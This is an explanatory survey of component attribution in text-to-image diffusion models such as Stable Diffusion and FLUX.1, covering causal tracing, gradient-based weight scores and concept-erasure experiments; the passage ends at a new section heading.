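# Component attribution in diffusion transformers and text-to-image generators

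## How text-to-image diffusion models work and what component attribution measures

Component attribution methods estimate how much each internal part of a neural network contributes to a chosen output. In a text-to-image generator, which turns a written prompt into a picture, that output is usually a concept, meaning anything a prompt can ask for and a viewer can recognise in the image, such as a dog, the style of Van Gogh, a colour or nudity. The parts, or components, range from single weights to whole layers, and researchers disagree about which kind to score. They score components to stop a generator from producing unsafe or copyrighted material, to correct its regular mistakes, or to make requested changes to a picture.

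### From noise to a picture

Diffusion models are the leading approach to the task. A diffusion model learns to undo a process that ruins images, and Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave a recipe that later systems adapt. Training takes a picture $x_0$, draws Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mixes the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

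Here $t$ is the timestep, a number for the noise level. As $t$ rises, $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from almost 1 to almost 0, so $x_t$ passes from a clean picture to pure noise. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ then estimates which noise went in, and training adjusts the weights to lower the squared error of the estimate:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,c,\epsilon,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

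The symbol $c$ stands for the encoded prompt, which text-to-image models add to the original recipe.

Generation starts from pure noise at the highest timestep. The network predicts the noise, the sampling procedure subtracts a scaled part of that prediction, and the slightly cleaner result goes back into the same network at a lower timestep. Each pass is called a denoising step. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, but newer models need far fewer. The running example below is FLUX.1, a family of open-weight generators from the company Black Forest Labs. *What Concepts Lie Within?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the FLUX.1-dev version with 28 steps, and *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) uses FLUX.1-schnell with four.

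FLUX.1 differs from the original method only in being a rectified flow model. Its noisy inputs lie on a straight line between picture and noise, $(1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$, and the network predicts the direction of travel along that line. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal et al., 2024) rewrites this objective as noise prediction with a different weighting of the noise levels. The two kinds of model therefore pose much the same problem for attribution, and the literature calls both diffusion models.

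Noising and denoising run entirely on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, rather than on pixels. The most powerful pixel-based models of 2021 took hundreds of GPU days to train. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) reduced the computation by first training an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and a decoder that restores it. Once denoising is finished, the decoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass.

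A text encoder, trained beforehand on other data, splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector. FLUX.1 uses two text encoders. T5, a language model, produces one vector per token, and CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, produces a single pooled vector for the whole prompt.

A network trained this way tends to follow its prompt only loosely, and most systems strengthen the prompt by classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training they replace the condition with an empty one at random, so that a single network learns to denoise both with and without it. At generation time they run the network both ways at every step and combine the two predictions:

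$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)$$

With $w=0$, the result is the ordinary conditional prediction. A larger $w$ exaggerates the prompt's effect, so the images match the prompt more closely but vary less. (The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) defines guidance strength as $1+w$, so a strength of zero there means the prompt is ignored.) Guidance complicates attribution because a component may act in the prompted pass, the unprompted pass or both. Mazur and colleagues note that their analysis of Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses this scheme, explains only the prompted pass. FLUX.1-dev takes the guidance strength as an input to the network, so an explanation of that model holds for one setting of the strength.

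### Where the text enters

The prompt influences the image mainly through attention layers in the denoising network. An attention layer computes a query vector for each position that receives information, and a key and a value vector for each position that can supply it. The match between a query and a key determines a weight, and the receiving position gets the weighted sum of the values. Each layer has several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different learned projections.

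Rombach and colleagues used a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the latent grid in stages and enlarges it again. At several depths they inserted cross-attention layers, which compute

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

with the queries $Q$ taken from the image and the keys $K$ and values $V$ from the encoded prompt ($d$ is the length of a key vector). Other layers handle the relations between one part of the picture and another. In this design the encoded prompt stays the same from the first layer to the last, and everything it contributes to the picture passes through the key and value projections of the cross-attention layers. That makes those projections an obvious place to look for a concept.

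Esser and colleagues considered a fixed text representation suboptimal, and for Stable Diffusion 3 they built the multimodal diffusion transformer, or MM-DiT. It divides the latent into two-by-two patches, turns each patch into a token, and joins the image and text tokens in one sequence. The two kinds of token have separate weights, but a joint attention operation covers the whole sequence. After attention, image and text tokens pass through separate MLP sublayers, which are small feed-forward networks that process one token at a time. Every sublayer adds its output to a running total for each token, called the residual stream. This makes attribution easier because each component's contribution is a term in a sum, which an experimenter can delete or replace.

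FLUX.1 has 19 of these double-stream blocks. The text and image tokens then go as one sequence through 38 single-stream blocks, which apply the same weights to both (*FLUX.1 Kontext*, 2025). Each of the 57 blocks has 24 attention heads, for a total of 1,368. A 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 32 by 32 grid of 1,024 image tokens, each covering 16 by 16 pixels, and the prompt occupies 512 text tokens.

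Each head therefore produces, at every denoising step, a square table of attention weights with 1,536 rows and 1,536 columns. Zhang and colleagues divide it into four blocks, with $c$ for text and $x$ for image:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} A^{cc} & A^{cx} \\ A^{xc} & A^{xx} \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row of the attention matrix corresponds to a token that receives information, and each column to a token that supplies it. $A^{cc}$ relates text tokens to each other, $A^{xx}$ does the same for image tokens, and $A^{cx}$ carries image information into the text tokens. The bottom-left block, $A^{xc}$, contains the weights image tokens place on text tokens, and plays the same role as cross-attention in a U-Net. Zhang and colleagues label this block "Image-to-Text" because the queries come from the image, although the information flows from text to image.

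Joint attention differs from cross-attention in how it weights the prompt. In a joint layer, each image token's attention weights sum to one over all 1,536 tokens, so it can give more weight to the prompt only by giving less to the image. In a cross-attention layer, the weights cover only the prompt. The text tokens in a joint layer also change from block to block. By the tenth block, the token for "dog" contains information from other words and from the partly formed image, and some of its original information may have moved to neighbouring tokens. The prompt also affects the image outside image-to-text attention. In FLUX.1, as *SHIFT* (2026) describes, the network combines the pooled prompt vector with the timestep and uses the result to rescale and gate the computation inside every block. This second route is probably narrow, because the pooled vector keeps only coarse information about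 the prompt, a point Esser and colleagues take from Podell and colleagues. Still, it means that blocking attention to a word does not cut off the prompt completely.

### What can receive a score

The smallest component is a single weight. Models have too many weights to test one at a time, so researchers usually rank them with gradients, which estimate the effect of a small change in each. A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP sublayer. Attention heads are larger, and the 1,368 in FLUX.1 are few enough to test individually. Whole MLP sublayers are larger still, and FLUX.1's double-stream blocks contain 38 of them, one per stream in each block. Sparse features come from a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that researchers train afterwards to re-express an activation as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary, so they are not components of the original network.

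Large units are easy to test but tend to serve many concepts, so switching one off also damages concepts other than the target. Working with small units could be more precise, but it requires approximate scores or an auxiliary network that has its own errors.

Two related lines of work use similar terms but differ from component attribution. Data attribution identifies the training examples from which the model learned to produce an image or, in *Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025), a single concept. Saliency methods such as *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) produce heat maps that show where a concept appears in an image, but do not identify which parts of the network put it there.

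### Three kinds of evidence

Claims that a component is responsible for a concept rest on three kinds of observation. The easiest to obtain is activity, meaning that the component responds strongly when the concept is in the prompt or the picture. Ablation goes further. The experimenter switches the component off, usually by setting its output to zero, and checks whether the concept disappears. In activation patching, the experimenter records the component's output in one generation, inserts it into another, and checks whether the concept appears there too. The image-editing paper *ReFlex* (2025) works this way on FLUX.1, injecting intermediate features from the generation of a source image into the generation of a target.

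A made-up network shows how these can differ. Suppose it draws a cat whenever a "cat" signal reaches strength 1 and an "animal" signal is on. Heads A and B each add 1 to the cat signal on cat prompts and nothing on dog prompts. Head C turns on the animal signal on both cat and dog prompts. Head D responds to the word "cat", but no later layer uses its output.

| Head | Active on cat prompts | Ablating it alone removes the cat | Patching it into a dog picture brings a cat |
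|---|---|---|---|
| A (or B) | yes | no | yes |
| C | yes | yes | no |
| D | yes | no | no |

All four heads pass the activity test, including one that does nothing. Ablation misses A and B because each can compensate for the loss of the other, and it picks out C, which has no particular connection with cats. Patching finds A and B, but only because the animal signal is already on in the dog picture. In a picture of an empty lawn, patching A alone would produce nothing. An ablation result therefore depends on what else in the network can do the same job, and a patching result depends on what the receiving picture already contains.

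Activity and causal effect also disagree in real models, sometimes in the opposite direction, when a component is inactive on the concept's own words but still matters. Mazur and colleagues studied the prompt for a baseball bat on a table and found five sparse features that activate on words such as "batter" and "glove" but not on "baseball bat". They suppressed these features across 16 prompts with three random starting noises each. In 87.5% of the images, the object kept its shape but was no longer recognizable as a baseball bat, and looked something like a plain wooden stick. Ranking features by their activity on the words "baseball bat" would have missed all five.

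In that experiment, Mazur and colleagues multiplied the features' activations by −15 rather than zeroing them, as a strict ablation would. This reverses and magnifies what the features write, so zeroing might have had a smaller effect. Within selected heads, Zhang and colleagues zero only the weights that lead from image tokens to the concept's own token, which is milder than switching off a whole head. Papers describe all of these operations as suppression, so readers comparing results have to check which one each paper used.

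### Why a picture is harder to explain than a label

An image classifier runs once and outputs one number per label, so an analyst can explain the label "dog" by measuring how much each component adds to that label's number. A diffusion model runs repeatedly to produce one image and doesn't output a number for each label.

A diffusion model uses the same weights at every denoising step. Over 28 steps, the 1,368 heads of FLUX.1 produce 38,304 outputs for one picture. A head's score must therefore be either an average over the steps, as when Zhang and colleagues map the heads that respond to "nude", or tied to specific steps. Each step also takes the previous step's result as its input, so ablating a component only at the first step changes the input to every component at all later steps. The final picture combines the ablation's direct effect with its effects through those later steps.

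The output, moreover, is several hundred thousand pixel values, none of which stands for "dog". Someone has to decide whether a dog is there. Park and colleagues write the presence of a concept $k$ as a probability $p(k \mid x)$ judged on the finished image $x$ and averaged over many generations, and the same device gives ablation a definite meaning. The effect of a component $j$ on the concept is

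$$\Delta_j(k) = \mathbb{E}\big[p(k \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p(k \mid x^{(-j)})\big]$$

where $x^{(-j)}$ is the picture that results from the same prompt and starting noise with component $j$ switched off. The average matters because a prompt yields a different picture for each starting noise, and a single striking pair of images may owe something to luck.

The measurement therefore depends on the judge that supplies $p(k \mid x)$. Zhang and colleagues count a picture as sexual when NudeNet, an automatic nudity detector, reports it above a confidence threshold of 0.7, and a different threshold would change their percentages. Mazur and colleagues had people compare pairs of pictures without knowing which one came from the altered network. In the experiments with three annotators, Cohen's kappa between pairs of annotators (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was between 0.71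 and 0.80, which is good but not perfect. An automatic judge that relabelled the pictures agreed with the human annotator on the direction of one comparison but found a smaller gap. The wording of the question also matters. A judge asked only whether a bat is on the table might say yes to the wooden stick, and the result above would largely disappear.

Five measures recur in the experiments on these models:

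- CLIP score: how closely a picture matches a text, computed from the similarity of CLIP's encodings of the two; higher means a closer match.
- FID (Fréchet inception distance): how far the statistics of one set of pictures lie from those of another set; lower means more alike.
- LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity): how different two paired pictures look, computed from the activations of a vision network; despite the name, lower means more alike.
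- Classifier accuracy: the share of pictures in which a separately trained classifier recognises the intended concept.
- Vision-language model as judge: a model that takes a picture together with a written question, and whose answer serves as the label.

Whether a score is good depends on how it is used. When Zhang and colleagues suppress one painter's style, a low CLIP score and a high LPIPS indicate success on prompts for that painter but damage on prompts for other painters. FID also depends on the reference set. Ho and colleagues computed it against the training images to find out whether their samples looked real, while Zhang and colleagues compute it between a model's images before and after their intervention to measure how much the intervention changed them. In the second case, FID can be low even if the images are poor, provided they were equally poor before.

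## The view that a concept sits in a small set of weights

If a small set of weights holds a concept, zeroing those weights should remove the concept from a generator's images and leave everything else intact. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024) defend this view in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, replying to earlier work in which knowledge of a concept seemed to be spread across most of the U-Net.

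### Knowledge spread over layers

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) reported the earlier finding in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that other researchers had applied to language models. For each caption, they ran Stable Diffusion three times. The clean run used the caption as written. The corrupted run added Gaussian noise to the embedding of the words that name the concept, such as "Van Gogh", so that the picture no longer followed the caption. The restored run repeated the corruption but copied in one layer's activations from the clean run at every denoising step. They counted that layer as causal if the picture matched the caption again, meaning that its CLIP score was above a threshold they set from human ratings of ten prompts per attribute.

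The researchers tested the U-Net's 70 layers one at a time on objects, styles, colours and actions, and found that many different layers could restore an attribute. These layers were most concentrated in the half of the network that upsamples the latent, and the set changed with the attribute. The first self-attention layer could restore a style but not an object, a colour or an action. A cross-attention layer in the middle of the network could restore only actions. The other cross-attention layers did poorly, which surprised the researchers because all the text enters through cross-attention. In the text encoder, by contrast, the only causal state for every attribute was the first self-attention layer at the last token of the concept's name.

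Copying in a layer's clean activations tests whether that layer's output is enough to restore the concept. If twenty layers pass, each carries enough information by itself, so "distributed" here does not mean that each holds a twentieth of the concept. A layer can also pass by relaying what earlier layers computed. One of Basu and colleagues' checks suggests that this happens. When they corrupted the entire text embedding, restoring certain layers still brought the picture close to the original. Those activations must have contained nearly everything the caption contributed, whichever weights had put it there.

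*On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei et al., 2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, examines instead where a concept's text has to enter the model. The researchers gave most cross-attention layers the original prompt, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", and gave a few adjacent layers a neutral version that mentions only a painting. They then searched for the shortest run of layers where this substitution made the style disappear. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two adjacent layers were enough, starting at layer 8 for styles and layer 6 for objects. In Stable Diffusion XL, which has 70 cross-attention layers, a style took three layers and an object five. Five evaluators compared pictures with and without the substitution and confirmed the change in about 93% of cases.

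In every model tested except DeepFloyd, a few layers controlled each kind of attribute. In DeepFloyd, which uses a T5 text encoder, the location depended on the prompt. The controlling layers started at layer 6 for the British monarch and at layer 12 for the US president. Stable Diffusion 1.5 can therefore look distributed when the test restores activations and localized when the test swaps the text.

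### Blocks of a diffusion transformer

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, carried the text-swapping test over to transformers. They first rank the blocks by how much the concept's words write into the image. For text token $j$ and image token $i$ in a given block, the contribution is

$$\mathrm{cont}_{i,j} = \Big\lVert \sum_{h} \mathrm{attn}^{h}_{i,j}\, v^{h}_{j} W^{h}_{o} \Big\rVert_2$$

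Here $\mathrm{attn}^h_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from image token $i$ to text token $j$ in head $h$, $v^h_j$ is the text token's value vector, and $W^h_o$ is the head's output matrix. The formula adds up the heads' contributions and takes the length of the sum. Averaging this length over image tokens, prompts and starting noises gives each block one score for the concept.

This score measures activity, so Zarei and colleagues follow it with an intervention. They replace the prompt in the $K$ highest-ranked blocks with a neutral one ("a character" instead of "the Batman") and check whether the concept still appears in the image. In FLUX.1, where text tokens change from block to block, they run a second pass on the neutral prompt and copy its text stream into the chosen blocks.

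Zarei and colleagues used prompts covering 1,108 artists, along with characters, celebrities, landmarks, animals and sensitive content. To assess style, they used a network trained to compare the style of two pictures. In PixArt-α, a 28-block transformer that still receives its prompt through cross-attention, swapping the prompt in four blocks removed the recognisable style of about 80% of the artists. Removing Picasso's style took six to eight blocks, and removing Van Gogh's took about twelve. The researchers gave the language model GPT-4o the artists' names, grouped by the number of blocks, and it linked abstract, simple styles to few blocks and detailed, textured ones to many. This pattern rests on a language model's impression of a list of names, though the sample pictures fit it.

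The number of blocks a concept depends on varies with the concept and the model. In FLUX.1, two of the 57 blocks were enough for a visible drop in the score for copyrighted characters, while animals depended on many more. SANA, a ten-block transformer, concentrates most concepts in a narrow group of blocks, while PixArt-α spreads concepts more widely.

Two things limit what these counts can show. First, the ranking does not determine how many blocks a concept needs, so someone has to keep adding blocks until an outside measure shows that the concept is gone. Second, the ranking does not always pick the best blocks. Zarei and colleagues compared it on PixArt-α, using six blocks, with a brute-force search over every run of six neighbouring blocks. The search lowered the style score by 0.081 and the ranking lowered it by 0.070. The search found a better set even though it could only choose neighbouring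 blocks, so the blocks where the concept's words contribute most are not always the ones where the prompt matters most. The comparison was meant to show the ranking's speed, and the ranking was about 28 times faster.

### Few weights in many layers

Twelve of 28 blocks is 43% of the network, which makes it hard to call Van Gogh's style localized, but the style could still depend on few weights. In a transformer with 28 blocks of 20 million weights each, for example, a style might depend on 20,000 weights in each of twelve blocks. Testing whole blocks would correctly show that the style is distributed across twelve of them, while testing single weights would correctly show that it is localized to 240,000 of 560 million weights, or 0.04%.

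In block-level work, "localized" means that the responsible parts lie close together, while in weight-level work it means that they are few. Nguyen and colleagues claim only that the responsible weights are few. Their erasure procedure limits the share of weights it can zero in each row of a weight matrix, so the deleted weights cannot be concentrated in one small part of the network. At a limit of 0.1%, a row of 5,000 weights can lose at most five.

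### From masked runs to a gradient

Finding the few weights requires a score for every weight. Nguyen and colleagues call their method Component Attribution for Diffusion Model, or CAD, and take its starting point from Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, who worked mainly on image classifiers. Let $J(c,w)$ be any number that measures how strongly a network with components $w$ produces concept $c$. Zero some of the components and call the result $\tilde w$. Record the choice in a mask $m$, with $m_i = 0$ for a zeroed component and $m_i = 1$ for a component left alone. The method assumes that a linear function of the mask predicts the outcome:

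$$J(c,\tilde w) \approx \alpha_c^\top m + b_c$$

The coefficient $\alpha_{c,i}$ is the attribution of component $i$, the predicted drop in $J$ when that component is set to zero. The predicted drop for several components is the sum of their coefficients. The attribution model has no interaction terms, which is a bold simplification for a deep network. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that it is misspecified but defend it on the grounds that it predicts well.

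COAR (component attribution via regression) estimates the coefficients by experiment. It zeroes a random 5 or 10% of the components, which were convolutional filters or rows of weight matrices, then runs the network and records the output. After many such runs, it fits the coefficients by least squares. A classifier with 2,306 components took 50,000 runs, one with 22,720 took 100,000, and one with 82,944 took 200,000. On new random masks, the predictions correlated with the true outputs at 0.75, 0.65 and 0.76 respectively. The coefficients were also useful for editing. Zeroing eight of the 22,720 filters cut one classifier's accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% and left its overall accuracy about the same.

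The same experiment on a diffusion model would take far too much computation. CAD scores individual weights, and a U-Net has hundreds of millions of them, each needing its own coefficient. If each masked run generates one image in 50 denoising steps, even 100,000 runs for a single concept require five million passes through the network.

Nguyen and colleagues replace the experiment with a first-order Taylor expansion. Zeroing a set $S$ of weights moves each weight in the set by its own value, from $w_i$ to 0, and leaves the rest where they are. Let $g_i = \partial J/\partial w_i$ be the gradient for weight $i$, the slope of $J$ as that weight changes. If these slopes stayed constant along the way, the fall in $J$ would be

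$$J(c,w) - J(c,\tilde w) \approx \sum_{i\in S} w_i\,g_i$$

Comparing this with the linear model gives the score, weight times gradient:

$$\alpha_{c,i} \approx w_i\,g_i$$

A forward and a backward pass yield the gradient for all weights together, so no masked runs are necessary. A weight scores high if it is large and $J$ is sensitive to it. A large weight to which $J$ is indifferent scores near zero, as does a sensitive weight that is already almost zero. (Attribution patching applies the same approximation to activations.)

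The remaining choice is $J$. The presence of a chain saw in the finished picture would be the natural quantity, but its gradient would have to run back through every denoising step. CAD uses a substitute that needs one step at a time, and compares the noise the network predicts with and without the concept:

$$J(c,w) = \mathbb{E}_{x_t,t,\epsilon}\,\big\lVert\, \mathrm{sg}\big[\epsilon_w(x_t,t,c_b)\big] - \epsilon_w(x_t,t,c) \,\big\rVert^2$$

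The procedure generates pictures of the concept, adds noise to them at random timesteps, and runs the network twice on each noisy picture. One run uses the concept's prompt $c$, such as "parachute", and the other uses a base prompt $c_b$, which may be empty. $J$ is large if the word "parachute" changes the prediction a lot. The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ treats the base prediction as a constant. Zeroing weights with high positive scores should therefore pull the prompted prediction toward the base prediction, so that denoising no longer moves the image toward a parachute.

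This substitute is broader than the concept because, with an empty base prompt, $J$ measures everything the prompt changes, including the sky that tends to surround a parachute. Weights that help the network follow prompts in general may therefore get high scores too. The stop-gradient adds another error, because zeroing a weight also changes the unprompted prediction, which the score doesn't account for. Averaging over timesteps also gives each weight a single score for the whole of denoising.

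### A worked example

Suppose the difference between the two predictions is a single number, $w_1 + w_2 - w_3$, and $J$ is its square. If the weights are 3, 1 and 1, the difference is 3 and $J = 9$. The derivative of $J$ is twice the difference, or 6, for $w_1$ and $w_2$, and $-6$ for $w_3$.

| Weight | Value | Gradient of $J$ | Score (predicted fall in $J$) | $J$ after zeroing it alone | Actual fall |
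|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | 3 | 6 | 18 | 0 | 9 |
| $w_2$ | 1 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| $w_3$ | 1 | −6 | −6 | 16 | −7 |

The score has the right sign each time and ranks the weights correctly. For the two small contributions, it is also close to the actual change. For $w_1$, it predicts a fall of 18, which is twice the actual fall and more than $J$ could fall. Adding scores increases the error. For $w_1$ and $w_2$ together, the predicted fall is 24, but the actual fall is 8. The Taylor step is reliable for small changes, but for large ones it is better used to rank weights than to predict the size of the change.

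The ranking can also fail. Let $J = \min(1, w_1 + w_2)$ with both weights equal to 1, so either weight alone is enough for the maximum. Because the sum is 2, a small change in either weight leaves $J$ at 1, and both gradients and both scores are zero. Each score correctly predicts the effect of zeroing one weight, which also leaves $J$ at 1. But zeroing both weights lowers $J$ to 0, while the linear model predicts no change. The two weights play the same role as heads A and B in the made-up cat network.

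A regression on masked runs can do better here. If the runs cover all four combinations of the two weights equally often, least squares gives each weight a coefficient of 0.5, because the runs missing both weights pull the average down. The advantage shrinks when the masks are sparse. If each run zeroes a random 5% of the weights, both weights are missing in only one run in 400, and the coefficients fall to about 0.05. How much this matters in a real generator depends on how redundant the generator is. One reason to expect some redundancy is that many U-Net layers could each restore a concept by themselves.

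### How well the predictions match

Nguyen and colleagues checked the approximation on Stable Diffusion 1.4. In each of 1,000 trials, they zeroed a small random set of weights and compared the actual change in $J$ with the sum of the scores. They describe the correlation as good.

Shah and colleagues had already tried the same product of gradient and parameter as a baseline for COAR, with much weaker results. On their three classifiers, it correlated with the true effects at 0.24, 0.17 and 0.54. Zeroing components one at a time and adding up the measured effects reached only 0.52, 0.34 and 0.65, so part of the shortfall comes from interactions that single-component measurements can't detect. Their test was also harsher than the CAD test because it removed whole filters or rows, 5 to 10% of them at once, which takes the network much further from the point where the gradient was valid.

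Neither test covers the case the erasure results depend on, where the highest-scoring weights in every row are deleted together, as with $w_1$ in the table. Random sets mix positive and negative scores, most of them tiny. A good fit on those sets supports the scores in general but doesn't guarantee the forecast for the selected set. The effect on actual pictures is a separate question, since $J$ is only a stand-in for them.

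### Erasing objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4

Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that removing a small number of components stops the model from generating a concept without affecting other concepts. They tested this on ten object classes, including chain saws, churches, parachutes and tench (a fish). For each class, they zeroed the top 0.1% of positive weights in the U-Net's feed-forward layers, generated 500 pictures per class, and labeled them with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier.

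They compared CAD with several erasure methods. UCE rewrites the cross-attention projections with a closed-form formula, ESD fine-tunes the network, and *ConceptPrune* (2024) removes neurons. The table gives the percentage classifier accuracy after erasing "chain saw", followed by the average over all ten erasures, calculated from the individual results.

| Method | Chain saw | Other classes | Average, erased class | Average, other classes |
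|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.0 | 79.2 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| CAD | 0.0 | 69.2 | 1.8 | 71.2 |
| UCE | 0.0 | 75.7 | 3.3 | 78.9 |
| ESD | 0.4 | 29.2 | 0.7 | 51.2 |
| *ConceptPrune* | 1.0 | 64.0 | 13.3 | 66.0 |

The first part of the hypothesis holds up well on these objects, but the second doesn't hold strictly. CAD lowers the other classes' scores by seven points on average, and by almost fourteen when the erased object is the garbage truck. Nguyen and colleagues concede that some of the deleted weights serve several concepts. They saw the same with painters, where erasing Rembrandt's style also affected Caravaggio's. When they varied the share of deleted weights, most of the damage to other classes came after the erased class's score had already dropped to almost nothing, so deleting a smaller share might be enough for some objects.

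UCE preserves the other classes better than CAD but fails on different objects. It leaves churches at 15.2% and garbage trucks at 15.6%, while CAD leaves them at 1.6% and 3.8%. UCE takes 9 seconds per object, CAD takes 66, and ESD takes over an hour and a half. CAD is competitive as an erasure tool but not the best. It shows that deletion alone, with no retraining or replacement values, can remove an object.

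The effect depends heavily on where the deleted weights are. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in other parts of the U-Net. In the self-attention layers, the erased class fell to 5.3% on average and the others to 58.0%. In cross-attention, the erased class kept 25.4% and the others dropped to 42.3%. In the residual connections, the figures were 19.0% and 20.9%, so the effect was hardly selective. The finding of sparse, separable weights therefore applies to the feed-forward layers. The cross-attention result seems odd given the text-swapping experiments, in which a few cross-attention layers controlled a whole style. But swapping the text leaves a layer's weights working normally on a different prompt, while zeroing key and value weights damages the layer's processing of every prompt that uses them.

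The results also vary across models. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, nine of the ten objects fell to 6.4% or below, but churches stayed at 38.0%. There is little evidence for diffusion transformers. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, an MM-DiT, Nguyen and colleagues report only the erasure of nudity. Zeroing at most 0.03% of the weights cut detections on a benchmark of risky prompts from 514 to 157, a fall of 69%, and lowered the CLIP score on ordinary captions from 32.1 to 30.6. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, where they zeroed 0.075% of the weights, detections on the same benchmark fell from 798 to 43 and the CLIP score barely changed. Zeroing a smaller share of the weights may explain part of the weaker result on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Concepts in a joint-attention model may also be harder to separate weight by weight, but these figures are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

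### Weights that hold a concept back

In the worked example, zeroing $w_3$ raised $J$ from 9 to 16. Nguyen and colleagues call such weights negative components and predict that removing them makes a concept more likely to appear. Causal tracing could not have found them because it only identifies layers that restore a concept.

The classifier recognised only 7.2% of the cassette players generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4. Removing the negative weights raised this to 27.6%. Recognition also rose for chain saws (from 69.0% to 98.2%), churches (76.2% to 93.8%), gas pumps (79.0% to 94.6%) and tench (80.4% to 93.4%). Recognition of the other classes fell by 0.4 to 4.0 points. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, parachutes improved from 63.2% to 96.4%, but cassette players only from 15.6% to 18.6%.

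A second experiment instead enlarged the negative weights, which should suppress the concept. At 1.5 times their original size, accuracy on the target classes stayed at 78%. At twice the size, it fell to 3.5%, and accuracy on the other classes fell to 70.6%. At three times, accuracy on the other classes was down to 35.8%. A linear model of $J$ would predict a steady effect, with half the change seen at double size already present at 1.5 times. A classifier's output can flip abruptly while $J$ changes smoothly, but the jump is still a reason for caution about reading the scores as amounts of effect.

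The normal function of the negative weights is less clear than their name suggests. They might inhibit the concept. They might equally support a competing concept, for instance by drawing a radio when the prompt asks for a cassette player, so that removing them makes the cassette player more likely to appear. The small losses in other classes would fit the second explanation.

Nguyen and colleagues use separate rankings to find the positive and negative weights. For the positive weights, they compare prompted and unprompted noise. For the negative weights, they measure how well the network denoises five real photographs of the object, chosen because the classifier labels them correctly. These photographs add information about the object from outside the network, so some of the gain may come from fitting the network to them, with deletion as the only permitted change.

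### Concept neurons and skilled neurons

An older result makes that possibility hard to dismiss. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Cones*, wanted Stable Diffusion 1.4 to draw one particular subject, such as a certain cat, from a few photographs of it. They defined a loss $L$ that is low when the network reproduces the subject under an invented name, and searched the key and value weights of the attention layers for those where

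$$\theta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} > 0$$

Shrinking such a weight lowers the loss. They computed the product at several points as the weights shrank, summed the results, and set to zero every weight whose total passed a threshold. They called these weights concept neurons. With no other training, the network could then generate the subject when prompted.

The product is CAD's score with a loss in place of $J$. Since a low loss corresponds to a high $J$, the signs are reversed. The concept neurons of *Cones* therefore match CAD's negative components, and switching off either makes the concept appear. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish the two methods by saying that *Cones* inserts new objects while CAD strengthens knowledge the model already has. But the network had never learned this particular cat, so the zeroed weights can hardly have been suppressing knowledge of it. Zeroing them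 built the cat out of more general abilities. Shah and colleagues similarly remark that ablation shifts activations away from their normal range rather than removing the component from the computation. A deletion that changes the picture as intended shows that the weights influence the concept, but not that they stored or suppressed it.

*Cones* is still impressive as evidence for sparsity. One subject took about 1.3% of the attention weights, and the sets for a cat and a wooden pot overlapped by only 2.4% in the layer that Liu and colleagues examined. Zeroing both sets at once produced both subjects in one picture. The results scored 0.725 on CLIP similarity to the photographs, close to the 0.731 of DreamBooth, which fine-tunes the whole network. With four subjects at once, *Cones* scored 0.653 against DreamBooth's 0.597, after a further round of selection among the combined weights.

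In *Cones*, "neuron" means a single weight. Other researchers use the word for larger units and choose them by activity. In their 2024 work on text swapping, Basu and colleagues looked for such neurons in the layers they had found in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They compared the outputs of the key and value projections on prompts with and without an artist's name, ranked the 1,280 output positions by the size of the difference, and switched off the top ones. Switching off 50 to 100 visibly weakened a style. Switching off more removed more of the style but also reduced picture quality, which they attributed to neurons that also carry other features.

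*ConceptPrune* targets the hidden units of the 16 feed-forward layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the kind of layer in which CAD later had its best results. It runs the model on prompts that contain the concept and on matched reference prompts, from identical starting noise, and compares the activations over the first denoising steps. It labels the units that stand out for the concept "skilled neurons" and prunes them. The original experiments erased artists' styles, objects and nudity, and compared the results with those of fine-tuning methods and UCE.

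*ConceptPrune* differs from CAD mainly in the evidence it uses for ranking. It picks units that respond to the concept, while CAD picks weights whose removal should reduce the concept's effect on the predicted noise. In a comparison on ten objects, CAD erased more and damaged less, with the widest gap on gas pumps, where *ConceptPrune* left 36.8% and CAD left 0.2%. This result favours CAD's gradient score, but Nguyen and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 where *ConceptPrune* had used 1.5. They also had to choose a *ConceptPrune* threshold that the original paper does not specify, and a different value might have narrowed the gap.

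## The view that a few attention heads carry a concept

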